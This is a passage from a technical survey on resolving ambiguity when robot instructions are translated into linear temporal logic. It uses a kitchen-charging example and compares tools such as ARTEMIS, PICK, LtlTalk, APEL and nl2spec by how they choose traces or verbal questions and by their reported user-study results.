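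For the four kitchen candidates, log₂ n is 2, but two questions aren't always enough because no trace splits the candidates evenly. If φ1 accepts a trace, so do φ2 and at least one of φ3 and φ4, so at least three candidates accept it. If φ1 rejects the trace, only φ2 can accept it.

A person who means φ1 always has to answer three questions, no matter how the traces are chosen. Only behaviours like {} separate φ1 from φ2, only those like {c} separate it from φ3, and only those like {c,k} separate it from φ4.

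Mendoza and colleagues acknowledge that about log₂ n traces aren't always enough for n candidates. If no two candidates share a trace, for example, a "no" removes only one of them. They argue that this number suffices for all but a vanishing fraction of possible candidate sets as n grows. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of acceptance and rejection, and when n is large, nearly all of them split the candidates almost evenly, so most sets should have at least one trace that produces such a split.

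But the readings of a single sentence are variations on one idea and often contain one another, unlike a random set of formulas. Of the 16 conceivable patterns for four candidates, six split them two against two. The kitchen formulas allow only five patterns, none of which is an even split. So whether the number of questions stays logarithmic in practice depends on what real requirements look like.

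### ARTEMIS: balanced traces for parts of a requirement

ARTEMIS is built for requirements much longer than the kitchen instruction. Its language model translates the requirement into a structured language instead of directly into LTL. A structured language is a restricted form of English in which every sentence has exactly one LTL translation. One such language, FRETish, has fields for when a rule applies, what triggers it, and what must happen and when. For instance, "upon limit" means the first time a sensor limit is exceeded, and "whenever limit" means every time.

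The model also breaks the requirement into parts. For example, one autopilot requirement includes the phrases "Exceeding sensor limits" and "shall latch an autopilot pullup". ARTEMIS offers two structured versions of the first phrase and nine of the second, including "immediately pullup", "at next point pullup" and "eventually pullup". The user checks that the parts preserve everything in the original sentence, then judges traces for one part at a time.

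To produce those traces, ARTEMIS needs a formula for a part on its own, which Mendoza and colleagues call a proxy. For example, if nothing fails and the limit is exceeded only at the first step, the complete formula G((¬fail ∧ limit) → X pullup) is true exactly when X pullup is, so X pullup can serve as the proxy. The user then sees traces that include only the pullup. If an answer rules out a proxy, ARTEMIS removes every complete candidate containing the part it stands for.

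Breaking up a requirement makes each question simpler but doesn't reduce the ideal number of questions. The two versions and the nine versions combine into 18 complete candidates, which need at least five yes/no questions in the worst case. Handled separately, the two sets need one and four questions, which is also five in total. Mendoza and colleagues show a run that gets from nine versions to one in three questions, but three yes/no answers can distinguish at most eight versions, so if all nine differ in meaning, some of them need a fourth question. Breaking up the kitchen instruction would help little because it has only two basic facts.

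The evaluation used five datasets with 218 requirements in total. Each method generated ten candidates per requirement and succeeded if at least one was equivalent to a formula that experts considered plausible. The table gives ARTEMIS's accuracy divided by that of the best competing method.

| Dataset | Requirements | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator (medical device) | 121 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
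| Robotics (human-robot teams in nuclear work) | 46 | 1.57 | 1.73 |
| LMCPS (aviation, from Lockheed Martin) | 15 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| DeepSTL (driving, robotics, electronics) | 14 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Thales (indoor positioning) | 22 | 1.33 | 2.83 |
| All | 218 | 1.57 | 1.43 |

This measure shows whether the list includes a good candidate. ARTEMIS found no plausible candidate for 14.22% of the requirements, even with up to 1,000 candidates for each.

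For the effort comparison, Mendoza and colleagues added expert formulas to the lists so that a plausible candidate was always available. They gave the same lists to LtlTalk and counted how many traces a user would have to judge with each tool. A program, not a person, accepted or rejected each trace according to an expert's formula. ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer traces on average, and 2.52 times fewer for requirements with more than ten candidates. The largest reduction for a single requirement was 10.83 times in the abstract and results, but 10.38 in the conclusion. The maximum for any requirement was 11 traces with ARTEMIS and 93 with LtlTalk.

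The counts follow log₂ n closely, so uneven lists like the kitchen one seem to cause fewer problems in these datasets than they could have. But the count is an incomplete measure of effort. It excludes the work of checking the parts, which the researchers consider negligible, and treats all traces as equally hard. ARTEMIS's traces had up to six times fewer variables (1.4 times fewer on average) but were slightly longer, at 3.1 steps against 2.61. When a trace shows only the pullup, the person must also work out that the limit is exceeded at step 1. A person could miss this and answer wrongly, which a simulated user would never do.

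### Starting from millions of formulas

Roy and Huang dispense with the translator's shortlist. Their program starts with ten traces that a teacher has labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It generates every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels, a set known as the version space, and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis. Then it repeats these steps:

1. It picks a rival from the version space and looks for a trace that separates the rival from the hypothesis.
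2. If there is no such trace, it discards the rival without asking anything.
3. Otherwise the teacher labels the trace, and the program removes every formula that disagrees with the label. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.

The program stops when it can't distinguish any remaining formula from the hypothesis. Roy and Huang prove that the resulting formula is equivalent to the intended one if the intended formula is within the size limit and the search never misses a distinguishing trace. By their proof, the program asks at most one question fewer than the number of different meanings in the version space, the same n − 1 bound as before.

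In the experiments, the program stayed far below that bound. For the largest of the 36 target formulas, it generated up to 5.1 million formulas but needed only 20.9 labels on average and 32 at most, including the ten initial ones. A pairwise method can need few labels despite a very bad worst case because the program chooses each trace to separate a single pair but checks the label against every formula in the version space, and may remove thousands at once.

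The 20 targets that allowed arbitrary traces used an average of 16.2 labels, of which the program chose 6.2. The 16 targets in simulated environments averaged 12.5 labels. Subtracting ten for the initial traces probably understates how many of these the program chose, because some environment runs used only five labels in total, which suggests that repeated initial traces were counted once.

The order in which the program compared rivals made little difference. When it went through all of them, starting with those that had the most even splits lowered the average from 16.2 to 15.7, about 3%. Two differences between the experiments could explain why this reduction is so much smaller than the 2.52-fold saving from ARTEMIS. The ten initial labels may already have removed most of the formulas that a balanced trace would remove. Roy and Huang also considered the split of only one short trace for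 each rival, while ARTEMIS searches for a balanced trace across groups of candidates.

Order did matter when the program compared only three rivals per round and stopped if none of them led to a question. With the most similar rivals first, it found the target in only 64 of 100 runs on arbitrary traces, because those three were often rewritten versions of the hypothesis. With even splits first, it found the target in all 100. A program that limits its comparisons to save time should therefore avoid starting with near-duplicates.

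Two conditions made the task easier than it would be with a real user. The size limit was always the target's size plus one, which gave the program a rough estimate of the answer's length. The simulated teacher also never made a mistake, and a single wrong label would have permanently removed the intended formula from the version space.

### When people give wrong answers

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, tested the information-gain rule with human annotators. Their system, APEL, uses the language model Codex to turn a question such as "How old is the youngest person?" into several candidate SQL database queries. APEL then shows the annotator a small database and the result of each candidate query, and asks which result is right.

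After each answer, APEL multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of getting that answer if the candidate were correct, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A single answer that contradicts a candidate doesn't remove it. At first, Zhong and colleagues assumed that annotators answer correctly 70% of the time and otherwise pick an option at random, which makes 85% of answers to a yes/no question right. With the kitchen probabilities above, a yes to {} would then raise φ2 from 0.4 to 0.79 instead of to 1, and the expected gain would fall from 0.97 to 0.38 bits.

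The annotators were 11 university students with no SQL experience and no computer science degree. They worked on 240 questions, with an average of 2.5 students per question, and picked the right option 72% of the time. Once their answers were included, APEL's most probable query was correct for 75% of the questions, compared with 59% for Codex's top-ranked query. Database experts had also reached 75% when they originally wrote the queries. For 12% of the questions, no correct query was among the candidates, so better answers could have raised APEL's accuracy to 88% at most.

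PICK, Prasad and colleagues' tool for choosing between generated expressions, also allows for mistaken answers. It removes a candidate only after two answers against it, and in their studies it selected one only after at least four in its favour. These thresholds add many questions. If every answer could be trusted, the LTL tasks, which had three, seven and nine candidates, would need at most two, six and eight questions. Participants who ended with the correct formula judged a median of 8, 16 and 14 traces. Figures like these are a better starting point for estimating the length of a real session than log₂ n, which assumes that every answer is right.

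### Separating power against readability

A trace that splits the candidates well may be hard to judge. APEL limits its databases to 30 records for this reason. It generates large random databases, keeps the one with the highest expected gain, and then drops records a few at a time while trying to preserve that gain. The students saw databases of about eight records on average, but one question still required them to add 170115 and 50456. The number of records is a crude measure of difficulty, and the length of a trace probably is too, since a single step may list a dozen facts.

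In an example from Prasad and colleagues, a program searching for a string that separates several date patterns might choose 10-10-2012. A reader can't tell from this string whether the day or the month comes first. The date 22-04-2012 may separate the patterns less well, but its first number is clearly the day.

The clearer example can take more questions. Suppose the candidates are dd-mm-yyyy, mm-dd-yyyy, dd/mm/yyyy and mm/dd/yyyy. Two of them accept 10-10-2012, so the split is even and two questions always suffice. Only dd-mm-yyyy accepts 22-04-2012. A yes to that date ends the session, but a no leaves three candidates and may lead to two more questions. The person may also say no because of the hyphens, without having thought about the order of day and month.

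PICK deals with this by also asking the language model for examples and mixing them with the computed ones. It doesn't try to guarantee the greatest information gain, because Prasad and colleagues doubt that a mathematically optimal question helps much when people misjudge examples or are unsure what they want. It also stops searching for a better example after about a second to avoid keeping the person waiting. ARTEMIS took 18.89 seconds on average to generate traces, and over 40 minutes in the slowest case.

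A trace can sometimes be made clearer without changing how it splits the candidates. The shortest trace that separates φ4 from the other kitchen candidates is {c,k}, in which the robot is already charging in the kitchen when the trace begins. A person might wonder how it got there. In {}; {c,k}, the robot starts somewhere else, then goes to the kitchen and charges. The same candidates accept both traces. A program can therefore choose a split first and then look for the most natural trace that produces it. This doesn't work for the dates, because every date that both hyphenated patterns accept has two numbers that could each be the month. There the program has to weigh a clearer question against the risk of having to ask an extra one.

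## Questions that show a behaviour

Demonstration questions ask the person to judge behaviours that the program shows. In robotics, "demonstration" usually means that the person steers the robot through a task and a program learns from the recording. That is harder for the person, who would have to think of the cases that matter to the kitchen rule, such as a day with no kitchen errand, and act them out. Unacceptable behaviour is even harder to demonstrate. *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) points out that people can easily show a robot doing a task but get confused when asked to show how not to do it. With a demonstration question, the program finds the awkward case and the person only has to judge it.

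### From a trace to a picture

A trace is a list of facts, so the program has to turn it into something a person can look at. The table shows three ways of doing this for the trace {}; {c}; {k}, in which the robot charges and then enters the kitchen.

| Rendering | What the person sees | What it adds to the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of states | Three rows, each with "charging" and "in the kitchen" marked yes or no | Very little, though people may take each row for a fixed length of time |
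| Path on a map | A line from the bedroom to the charger in the hall and on to the kitchen | A starting point, a route, other rooms, the position of the charger |
| Simulation | A robot that drives to the charger, docks, and rolls into the kitchen | All of that, plus speed, the length of the charge and the objects in each room |

None of the four kitchen formulas includes a bedroom, a route or a speed. But the robot has to start somewhere on a map and move at some speed in a simulation, so the program chooses these details.

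Let h(p) be the trace that a picture p depicts. Different pictures can depict the same trace. For example, a robot that goes straight to the charger and one that first tours the house can both give {}; {c}; {k}. The person judges p, but the program records the verdict for h(p), which applies it to every other picture of that trace. This is safe only if the person would give all those pictures the same verdict. If the person objects to the tour of the house, the program draws a false conclusion about the formula.

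Rows of states carry the least risk of this, but they also look the least like anything people see at home. A map or a simulation is easier to recognise and gives people more to object to.

### One behaviour for each candidate

In *Formal Dialogue Model for Language Grounding Error Recovery* (2019), Danas, Nelson and colleagues proposed a dialogue for robots that move between rooms and landmarks. A neural network translates the command into LTL, and beam search keeps the ten most likely formulas. For each formula, the program looks for a trajectory that satisfies that formula and as few of the others as possible. The researchers call this "k-way" maximal semantic differencing, where "k-way" means that it compares any number k of candidates at once, while ordinary differencing compares two.

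The program uses Alloy, a tool that takes logical constraints and returns an example that satisfies them. Alloy's constraints are normally hard, meaning every example must satisfy them. Danas and colleagues added soft constraints, which the solver satisfies where it can but may break. The map, the robot's possible moves and the chosen candidate are hard constraints. The requirements that the trajectory violate each of the remaining candidates are soft. If these were hard too, the search would often fail, because there may be no trajectory that satisfies the chosen candidate and violates all the rest.

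That happens with three of the four kitchen candidates:

| Candidate that must accept | Trace the search can return | Others that reject it |
|---|---|---|
| φ1 | {c} or {c,k} | φ3 or φ4 |
| φ2 | {} | φ1, φ3 and φ4 |
| φ3 | {c,k} | φ4 |
| φ4 | {c} | φ3 |

The four searches give only three different behaviours, and none satisfies φ1 alone. Danas and colleagues plan to ask the user which trajectory is correct, but a person who means φ1 would accept two of the three, and a person who means φ2 would accept them all. When one candidate contains another, the program should ask separately whether each behaviour is acceptable.

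Their own example has the same difficulty. The command is "avoid room 1 until you go to landmark 1", and a wrong candidate swaps the two places, so the robot must avoid the landmark until it enters the room. Landmark 1 is inside room 1, just as a charger might be inside the kitchen, so every trajectory that satisfies the correct formula also satisfies the swapped one. The formulas differ only on trajectories where the robot enters the room somewhere other than the landmark, and the user has to reject one of these to reach the correct formula.

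On commands not seen in training, the network's first choice was correct 78–80% of the time, and the correct formula was among its top ten 98–99% of the time. Most of the remaining errors involved formulas longer than those in the training data. Finding the trajectories for ten candidates took 3–20 seconds on an 8×8 grid, but only 1–2 seconds when the program ignored the grid squares and reasoned about rooms and landmarks alone. Ignoring the squares also leaves out most of the route, so a person has less to object to.

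To test whether people can judge trajectories, Danas and colleagues recruited 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker did 38 tasks, deciding in each whether a trajectory satisfied a command. Earlier workers had found these commands hard to produce.

The scores seemed to fall into two groups. Of the 100 workers, 36 scored below 68%, one scored between 68% and 74%, and the rest scored 75% or more. Danas and colleagues set the low group aside as insincere because an earlier study had put the share of insincere workers on the platform at about 40%. They hadn't run a dip test, which checks whether a distribution has more than one peak. The similarity between 36% and 40% also doesn't show that these particular workers weren't trying. Someone who clicks at random gets 19 of the 38 tasks right on average, and gets 25 or more right (66%) only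 about 4% of the time. So workers just below the cut-off may well have tried and misunderstood, and they are the people it is most important for a clarification program to identify.

From the scores of the remaining workers, Danas and colleagues estimate that asking users would raise accuracy from about 80% to 94–99%. They didn't test the whole system with users and leave that to future work. The range matches a simple calculation in which people rescue 75–100% of the cases where the correct formula is in the top ten but not first:

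80% + 0.75 × 19% ≈ 94%

80% + 1.00 × 19% = 99%

This assumes that a wrong answer never replaces a correct translation with an incorrect one. But the program doesn't know which translations are correct, so it has to ask about those too. If each case depended on one judgement and people were right 75% of the time, overall accuracy would be 0.75 × 99%, or about 74%, which is worse than without questions. People would have to be right about 81% of the time to match the accuracy without questions. If it took three judgements to reach the correct formula, as it does for φ1, and any mistake led to a wrong formula, 75% accuracy on each judgement would give 42% overall.

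Danas and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, because the workers were judging other people's commands and many said they would have worded them differently. This is reasonable, because someone who gave the command knows what they meant, while the workers had to guess it from the sentence. The study therefore measures how well people match a trajectory to a sentence, which isn't quite what they do when they answer a clarification question.

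### A recording first, then simulations

LtlTalk, Gavran and colleagues' tool, combines demonstrations by the user with demonstration questions. When it can't parse a command, it asks the user to steer a robot through the task in a simulated world of dry and wet tiles and coloured items. This gives it one acceptable trace, from which it derives unacceptable ones by making two assumptions:

- **No excessive trace.** If part of the recording had been enough, the user would have stopped there. So every shorter recording with the same beginning is unacceptable.
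- **No excessive effort.** The user wouldn't pick up two items if one was enough. So the same recording with fewer items picked up is unacceptable.

A solver then searches for formulas that fit these labels, giving priority to short ones whose operators and facts match words in the command. In the main experiment, it returned five formulas per command.

The assumption about length suits errands but not restrictions. If the person demonstrates the kitchen rule with {}; {c}; {k}, LtlTalk would treat {} and {}; {c} as unacceptable. φ1, φ2 and φ4 all accept {}; {c}, so only φ3 would remain, which requires the robot to visit the kitchen every time. Gavran and colleagues avoid part of this problem by limiting LtlTalk to tasks that change something in the world, which excludes rules such as φ2 that a robot can satisfy by doing nothing. The limit still allows φ1 and φ4, but the user would have to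 stop recording at the charger to keep them.

LtlTalk takes its two highest-ranked candidates and invents a world and a behaviour that satisfies one but not the other. In one example, the command is "take one red item from (7,4)", where (7,4) is a grid position. LtlTalk shows a world in which the only item at that position is a green triangle, and the robot takes it. The user says no, which removes the candidate "one item of any colour". Next, the robot takes one of two red items without having crossed a wet tile. The user says yes, which removes "every red item" and another candidate that required the robot to cross a wet tile first.

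The program can change the world shown in a question, so it can ask about cases that don't arise in the user's own surroundings. It could move the charger into the kitchen to distinguish φ1 from φ4, even if the real charger is in the hall. The user has to understand that the picture shows a hypothetical house, or they may reject it because the charger is in the wrong place.

*Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot Systems, Powered by Formal Methods* (Gavran, 2022) describes users approving or declining simulations of the robot in different situations, but neither it nor the original paper reports a study with users. The figures come from ten tasks with known target formulas, each run five times.

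| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs that ended with the target formula | 38 of 50 |
| Runs in which the target ranked first before any question | 15 of 50 |
| Runs in which the target was among the five candidates | 38 of 50 |
| Questions per run, on average | 2.4 |
| Total waiting time per run, on average | 9.6 seconds |

Whenever the target was among the candidates, the questions led to it. This is expected when the answers agree with a known target, and it doesn't show how well people judge simulations. Most of the waiting time went into generating candidates, while finding a distinguishing behaviour took less than a second on average.

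The recording and the command both mattered a great deal. LtlTalk recovered the target in only 9 runs without the hints from the command, and in 16 without the assumption about length.

Two tasks failed in all five runs because their formulas were longer than the limit. When Gavran and colleagues raised the limit, one still failed. The command was "get one item from (1, 2) and one from (3, 1)", and LtlTalk returned a formula that required the robot to collect them in that order. A recording has to show the two pickups in some order, and the program treated that order as part of the task. A second recording solved the problem. A person looking at a picture can make the same kind of mistake, by treating a detail as part of the question when it is there only because the picture had to show something in that place.

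### PICK: judging behaviours in pairs

PICK shows two behaviours at a time, and the person accepts each one, rejects it or marks it "unsure". Prasad and colleagues chose pairs because research on perceptual learning suggests that people notice small differences better when they see two examples side by side. If one candidate's language lies inside the other's, PICK can show a behaviour that both accept next to one that only the looser candidate accepts. For φ1 and φ2, those could be {c} and {}. If the languages merely overlap, it can show one behaviour that only the first candidate accepts and one that only the second accepts. The two behaviours may differ in more than one respect, but the production version can highlight the differences.

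All earlier judgements stay on the screen, so the person can compare them and change any that now look wrong. PICK recounts the votes after a change, which can bring back a candidate it had removed. If no candidate remains, the person rewrites the description and PICK applies the saved judgements to the new candidates. The judgements remain valid for the new list because each one concerns a behaviour rather than a formula.

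Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on regular expressions, which are patterns that a string of characters either matches or doesn't, and on access policies, which determine who may do what with a document or a server. They recruited people with programming experience through the platform Prolific and assigned 50 to each condition. In one condition, people chose from a list of candidates without seeing any examples. In the other two, they used PICK, with the candidates either visible or hidden. The table shows how many people in each condition got each problem right.

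| Problem | List only | PICK, candidates shown | PICK, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions: words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Regular expressions: 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Regular expressions: dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Regular expressions: variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access policies: accounting | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access policies: grading | 46% | 68% | 66% |
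| Access policies: technology | 46% | 60% | 64% |

PICK users did better on every problem, but the size of the gain varied a lot. Both versions of PICK significantly outperformed the list for the words, the dates and the accounting policy. Only the version with hidden candidates did so for times (p = 0.02), and only the version that showed them did so for grading (p = 0.04). Prasad and colleagues made 21 comparisons, so a result or two of that strength could arise by chance. No difference was significant for variable names or the technology policy.

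Thirteen of the people who had only the list said they regularly used or wrote regular expressions, but none of them got both the words and the dates right. The most common mistake with the words was choosing an expression that matched only words of even length. A person is unlikely to notice this by reading the expression, but would see it at once from a three-letter word that should match and doesn't.

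The large gain on the dates problem is harder to interpret because no candidate was correct, so the right response was to reject them all. Someone who judges examples carelessly also tends to end up with no candidate, which counted as success here. In the access-policy study, where a correct candidate was always available, people using PICK were two to four times as likely as the list group to eliminate every candidate. Prasad and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison and report it only as an observation. They see an advantage in ending up with no candidate, because the person then knows that something is wrong, whereas a subtly wrong policy may go unnoticed for a long time. That seems right for a household robot too, provided the person is willing to start again.

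Showing the candidates made no significant difference on any problem. But the groups were so small that even the gap between 66% and 84% for times was not significant, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. In the kitchen example, there is little reason to show the formulas to someone who can't read them.

#### Novices with PICK and trained people without it

For LTL, Prasad and colleagues gave 50 people three problems about a panel of coloured lights. According to the researchers' slides, the participants had essentially no knowledge of LTL. One problem was "Red is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first". The candidates were correct and incorrect formulas that people in *Little Tricky Logic* and its follow-up had written for the same sentences. The novices saw only traces drawn as rows of lights, not the formulas.

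The novices ended with the correct formula in 84 of 150 cases (56.0%). In the earlier surveys, people trained in LTL got the same problems right in 104 of 240 cases (43.3%) and 59 of 134 cases (44.0%). The novices' advantage was statistically significant for the "exactly one state" problem, but on the other two they didn't differ significantly from either trained group.

However, the trained people had to write a formula from a sentence, while the novices judged traces and the program worked out which formula fitted. Each problem gave the novices three, seven or nine candidate formulas, always including the correct one, so choosing at random would have been right about 20% of the time on average. Judging traces was also easier for every group in the follow-up survey.

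The result shows that a novice with PICK and a good list can do about as well as a trained person writing alone, which may be the more useful comparison for someone deciding whether to build such a tool. It doesn't show that judging traces is more reliable than reading formulas or sentences. To test that, researchers would have to give people with the same training the same list of LTL candidates, and have some judge traces while others read the candidates. The studies of regular expressions and access policies made this kind of comparison, but the LTL study had no group that read the candidates.

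The novices still failed in 44% of cases, even though the correct formula was always on the list. Like the workers in Danas and colleagues' study, they were judging traces against a sentence someone else had written. The lights had no routes, rooms or chargers that could distract the novices, so the study can't show what happens when a picture contains more than the formula mentions.

### A "no" without a reason

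Roy and Huang point out that a label shows whether a behaviour is acceptable but not why. This does little harm when the reason is one of the differences between the candidates. For example, the person might reject {} because the robot should have charged or because it should have visited the kitchen. The program removes φ2 in either case, and can ask about {c} next to tell the two reasons apart.

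It matters more when the correct formula isn't on the list. Suppose the person sees {c}; {k}; {}; {k}, in which the robot charges, visits the kitchen, leaves and goes back in. All four candidates accept this trace, because they govern only the first visit. If the person says no, every candidate is wrong, but the program can't tell from that answer which formula is right. The person may want the robot to charge before each visit, or may want only one visit per errand.

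The remedy is to change one fact and ask again. In {c}; {k}; {c}; {k}, the robot charges between the visits. If the person accepts this trace, the missing charge was the problem. If they reject it but accept {c}; {k}, the problem was probably the second visit itself. PICK sends earlier judgements back to the language model when the person revises the description, so a pair like this can also help the translator produce a better list.

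In Roy and Huang's example, a delivery robot picks up one object, then another, and then makes a delivery, and the user rejects this trace. The intended rule forbids a second pickup before the first delivery, but a user who thought that two pickups required two deliveries would also reject the trace. Asking about the same trace with another delivery at the end distinguishes the two rules, because it satisfies only the second. Roy and Huang's learner can also ask for the reason in words, which may be quicker when there are many possible reasons.

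### Objections to the picture

Suppose the program shows {c} on a map to find out whether a kitchen visit is compulsory. The robot starts in the bedroom and goes through the living room and the bathroom before reaching the charger in the hall. The person finds this route ridiculous and says no. The program treats the answer as a rejection of {c} and removes φ1, φ2 and φ4. That leaves φ3, which requires the robot to enter the kitchen, even though the person objected only to the route.

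This is an incidental-detail error, in which the person judges something in the picture that the formulas don't mention. None of these studies measured how often it happens, so only reasoning supports the following remedies.

To make the user's decision easier, Gavran and colleagues have LtlTalk's solver minimise the length of the trace and the number of facts that are true in the starting world. A shorter trace leaves less room for detours, but the shortest one isn't always the most natural.

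A pair of pictures can also keep the detail constant. The program can show {c} next to {c}; {k}, with the same route to the charger in both. All four candidates accept {c}; {k}, so a person who rejects both pictures is probably objecting to something the candidates share or something outside them, and the program shouldn't remove any candidates yet. A person who rejects only {c} has a reason that concerns the kitchen visit. The extra picture doesn't help to split the candidates, but it protects against removing them for the wrong reason.

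When an answer would remove most of the list, the program can draw the same trace again with a different route. If the verdict stays the same, the route probably wasn't the reason for it. If the verdict changes, the person cares about something that the trace doesn't record, and the program should find out what it is before discarding the answer. For example, a person who meant "fully charged" will reject a simulation of {c}; {k} in which the robot charges for a second, but accept one in which it charges for two hours. Both simulations have the same trace because it doesn't record the length of the charge, so the translator needs a new basic fact for it.

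### Showing that something never happens

φ1 and φ2 differ over {}, the behaviour in which nothing happens, and this is hard to show in a picture. If the program draws {} as a robot standing in the hall, a person who means φ1 may think the robot will charge later and accept the picture. The program then removes φ1, φ3 and φ4, and is left with a formula that doesn't require the robot to charge.

In LTLf, the question needs to show where the trace ends, because "always" in this logic means "always during the trace", as Saha and colleagues put it. The last row could read "End of the day: the robot switches off without having charged", or a simulation could end on a screen with the same message. A person who means φ1 can then see that the robot will not charge.

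LTL traces never end, so a finite picture has to show repetition. PICK ends every trace with one or more states that repeat forever, and draws an arrow from the last state back to the start of the repeating part. If the trace {c}; {k} repeats its last state, the robot stays in the kitchen forever, and a person might reject the trace for that reason alone. It is safer to add a state in which the robot is neither charging nor in the kitchen, and repeat that one.

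Some rules can be shown only with a loop. The formula c ∧ G(c → (X ¬c ∧ X X c)), adapted from an example by Saha and colleagues, makes the robot charge at every other step. A loop of {c} and {} satisfies it in LTL, but no trace satisfies it in LTLf, because each charging step requires another two steps later, so the trace can never end. A program that uses LTLf therefore has no acceptable behaviour to show for this formula, however long a trace it draws.

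People also have to understand the arrow. Participants in the PICK study first completed a tutorial and a few practice judgements with feedback. That is a lot of training for someone who only wants to keep a robot out of the kitchen, so at home a caption such as "and the same every day after that" would probably work better than the arrow.

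## Questions that put the difference into words

φ1 and φ2 differ only over days when the robot neither charges nor enters the kitchen, which φ2 allows and φ1 doesn't. Even for such a small difference, there are at least five ways to produce a verbal question.

| Method | What the program might ask |
|---|---|
| Back-translate every candidate | "Which do you mean? (a) The robot must charge at some point, and must stay out of the kitchen before then. (b) The robot doesn't have to charge. It must stay out of the kitchen until it does, and all day if it never does." |
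| Ask about one part of the rule | "Must the robot charge at some point?" |
| Describe a distinguishing trace | "Suppose the robot neither charges nor enters the kitchen all day. Is that all right?" |
| Have a language model write the question | "If nothing needs doing in the kitchen today, should the robot still charge?" |
| Ask about the kind of mismatch | "The robot did nothing all day. Is something required missing?" |

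A person who means φ1 answers (a), yes, no, yes and yes. So for each question, the program also has to work out which candidates each answer removes, and it can get this wrong even when the question reads well.

### A sentence for each candidate

The simplest back-translation replaces each symbol with an English phrase. ¬k U c becomes "The robot is not in the kitchen until it charges", which repeats the original instruction. φ2 becomes the same sentence with "or the robot is never in the kitchen" added. Someone who hasn't noticed that "until" might imply that the robot will charge will think the two sentences describe the same rule, and may pick either. A useful back-translation has to avoid the ambiguous wording of the original instruction.

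*Generating Disambiguating Paraphrases for Structurally Ambiguous Sentences* (Duan, Hill and White, 2016) describes a program that rewords an ambiguous English sentence to express each of two readings. In "He stopped Godzilla with the laser", for example, either he or Godzilla has the laser. The program takes the parser's most likely structure and the next most likely one that attaches a phrase to a different word, and writes a new sentence from each. It discards any that repeat the original or leave the ambiguous words in the same arrangement. It then parses the rest and keeps those whose most likely structure is the intended one. The example becomes "With the laser, he stopped Godzilla" for the first reading and the clumsy but clear "Godzilla with the laser was what he stopped" for the second.

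Workers on Mechanical Turk chose which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original sentence. If the program could produce only one usable paraphrase, they decided whether it meant the same as the original. The test used 1,030 sentences, with about five workers for each. The table shows how often the majority chose the right structure.

| What workers saw | All sentences | Sentences where the parser's second choice was right |
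|---|---|---|
| Two paraphrases | 71% | 63.2% |
| One paraphrase | 59.1% | 49.1% |

The last column matters most for a clarification program, because it covers the cases in which the person has to correct the program. With one paraphrase, workers did no better than chance in these cases. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the sentences with one paraphrase were the ones the program had difficulty rewriting, and they may have been harder for people too. Still, the result is a good reason not to show the person only the top-ranked candidate and ask "Is this what you meant?"

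Accuracy rose to 82.6% when all the workers agreed, but they all agreed on only 36% of sentences, and in a household usually just one person gives the instruction. These figures also leave out the 18.3% of sentences for which neither structure was better.

Back-translating every candidate gets harder as the list grows. To make the four kitchen candidates comparable, each translation would have to state whether the robot must charge, whether it must visit the kitchen and whether it may charge there. The person would then have to search four short paragraphs for differences the program has already computed.

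### One part of the rule

With the question "Must the robot charge at some point?", the person doesn't have to make this comparison, but the program can't read that question directly off the formulas. Aligning φ1 with φ2 gives G ¬k as the added part, which leads to a question like "Is it enough for the robot to stay out of the kitchen all day?" The shorter question is about F c, which appears in neither formula. The U in φ1 guarantees F c, and φ1 is equivalent to φ2 ∧ F c.

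The program can find F c by filling short templates such as F a with basic facts and simple combinations of them, instead of comparing text. It looks for an instance that one candidate entails and another doesn't. A candidate entails a formula if every trace it accepts satisfies that formula. Roy and Huang use a similar search to simulate a teacher's answers. Their search picks the strongest template instance that the correct formula entails but isn't equivalent to. A clarification program doesn't know the correct formula, but it can run the search on each candidate.

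| Pattern | Question | Candidates that entail it |
|---|---|---|
| F c | Must the robot charge at some point? | φ1, φ3, φ4 |
| F k | Must the robot go into the kitchen at some point? | φ3 |
| F (c ∧ ¬k) | Must the robot charge outside the kitchen at some point? | φ4 |

These questions split the candidates exactly as the traces {}, {c} and {c,k} do, so a person who means φ1 still has to answer all three. But a question in words can also split the candidates evenly, which no single trace can do. For example, the program could ask "Does the rule require a kitchen visit, or charging outside the kitchen?" If a yes means that the rule requires one of these in particular, the question separates φ3 and φ4 from φ1 and φ2. One more question would then identify the right formula.

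The question can also be read as asking whether at least one of the two things must happen. Under φ1 the answer is yes, because the robot has to charge somewhere, either in the kitchen or outside it. A person who means φ1 could therefore correctly answer yes, and the program would remove φ1. Because of this ambiguity, it is safer to ask three plain questions here than two clever ones.

### Tying the part to the person's own words

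A question about part of a rule is easier to understand if the person can see which of their words it concerns. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to translate a requirement into a complete formula and a list of sub-translations, each pairing a phrase with a piece of LTL. For example, in a requirement that forbids two grants from overlapping until something allows it, one sub-translation pairs the phrase "do not hold at the same time" with ¬(g0 ∧ g1).

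The tool runs the model several times, displays the sub-translation with the most votes and offers the others in a drop-down menu. The user can edit or delete a sub-translation or add a new one. The model then translates the sentence again with the corrected sub-translations in its prompt, and this repeats until the user approves the formula.

To show why people have to be involved, Cosler and colleagues give the sentence "a holds until b holds or always a holds", where the brackets could go in two places:

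a U (b ∨ G a) or (a U b) ∨ G a

On non-empty traces, however, these mean the same thing. If a holds up to some step and from that step on, it holds throughout. Both are φ2 with ¬k in place of a and c in place of b. A program that first looked for a distinguishing trace would find none and would not ask the person a question.

To test the tool, five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected a model to find hard. Codex translated 16 of them correctly (44.4%) before any corrections. Bloom, a weaker model, failed on 11 sentences that Codex had got right, but translated four of these correctly when given Codex's sub-translations. Good sub-translations therefore help a model, but don't guarantee that it will combine them correctly.

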